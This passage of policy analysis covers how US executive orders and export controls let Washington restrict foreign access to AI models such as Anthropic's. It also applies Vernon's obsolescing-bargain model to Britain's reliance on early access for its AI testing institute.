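American politics explains the timing better. Axios describes a month in which Trump delayed an executive order on reviewing new models, then signed a weaker one that ruled out mandatory licences. Ten days later his administration in effect imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. The law may also have shaped the order to Anthropic. Americans could have exploited the flaw in Fable 5 too, but export controls regulate what foreigners receive, so a worry about misuse became a ban by nationality. An ally has little chance to bargain over such a decision, because it may hear of it only when the service stops.

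The September request is closer to Vernon's model. Britain had spent three years building an institute, and much of its AI diplomacy, around early access that it could not compel. Washington then changed the terms, and British ministers had to lobby to restore the old ones. But unlike the host governments in Vernon's model, Washington did not announce any demand in return. If a later administration offered Britain early access in exchange for weaker AI rules or a lower tax on American technology companies, the bargain would be obsolescing in Vernon's sense. Britain would then be better off if Parliament had already made testing by the institute a condition of selling a model in the country. Washington could still forbid a company to comply, but the company would lose its British sales, and American officials would have to consider that loss before making the next request.
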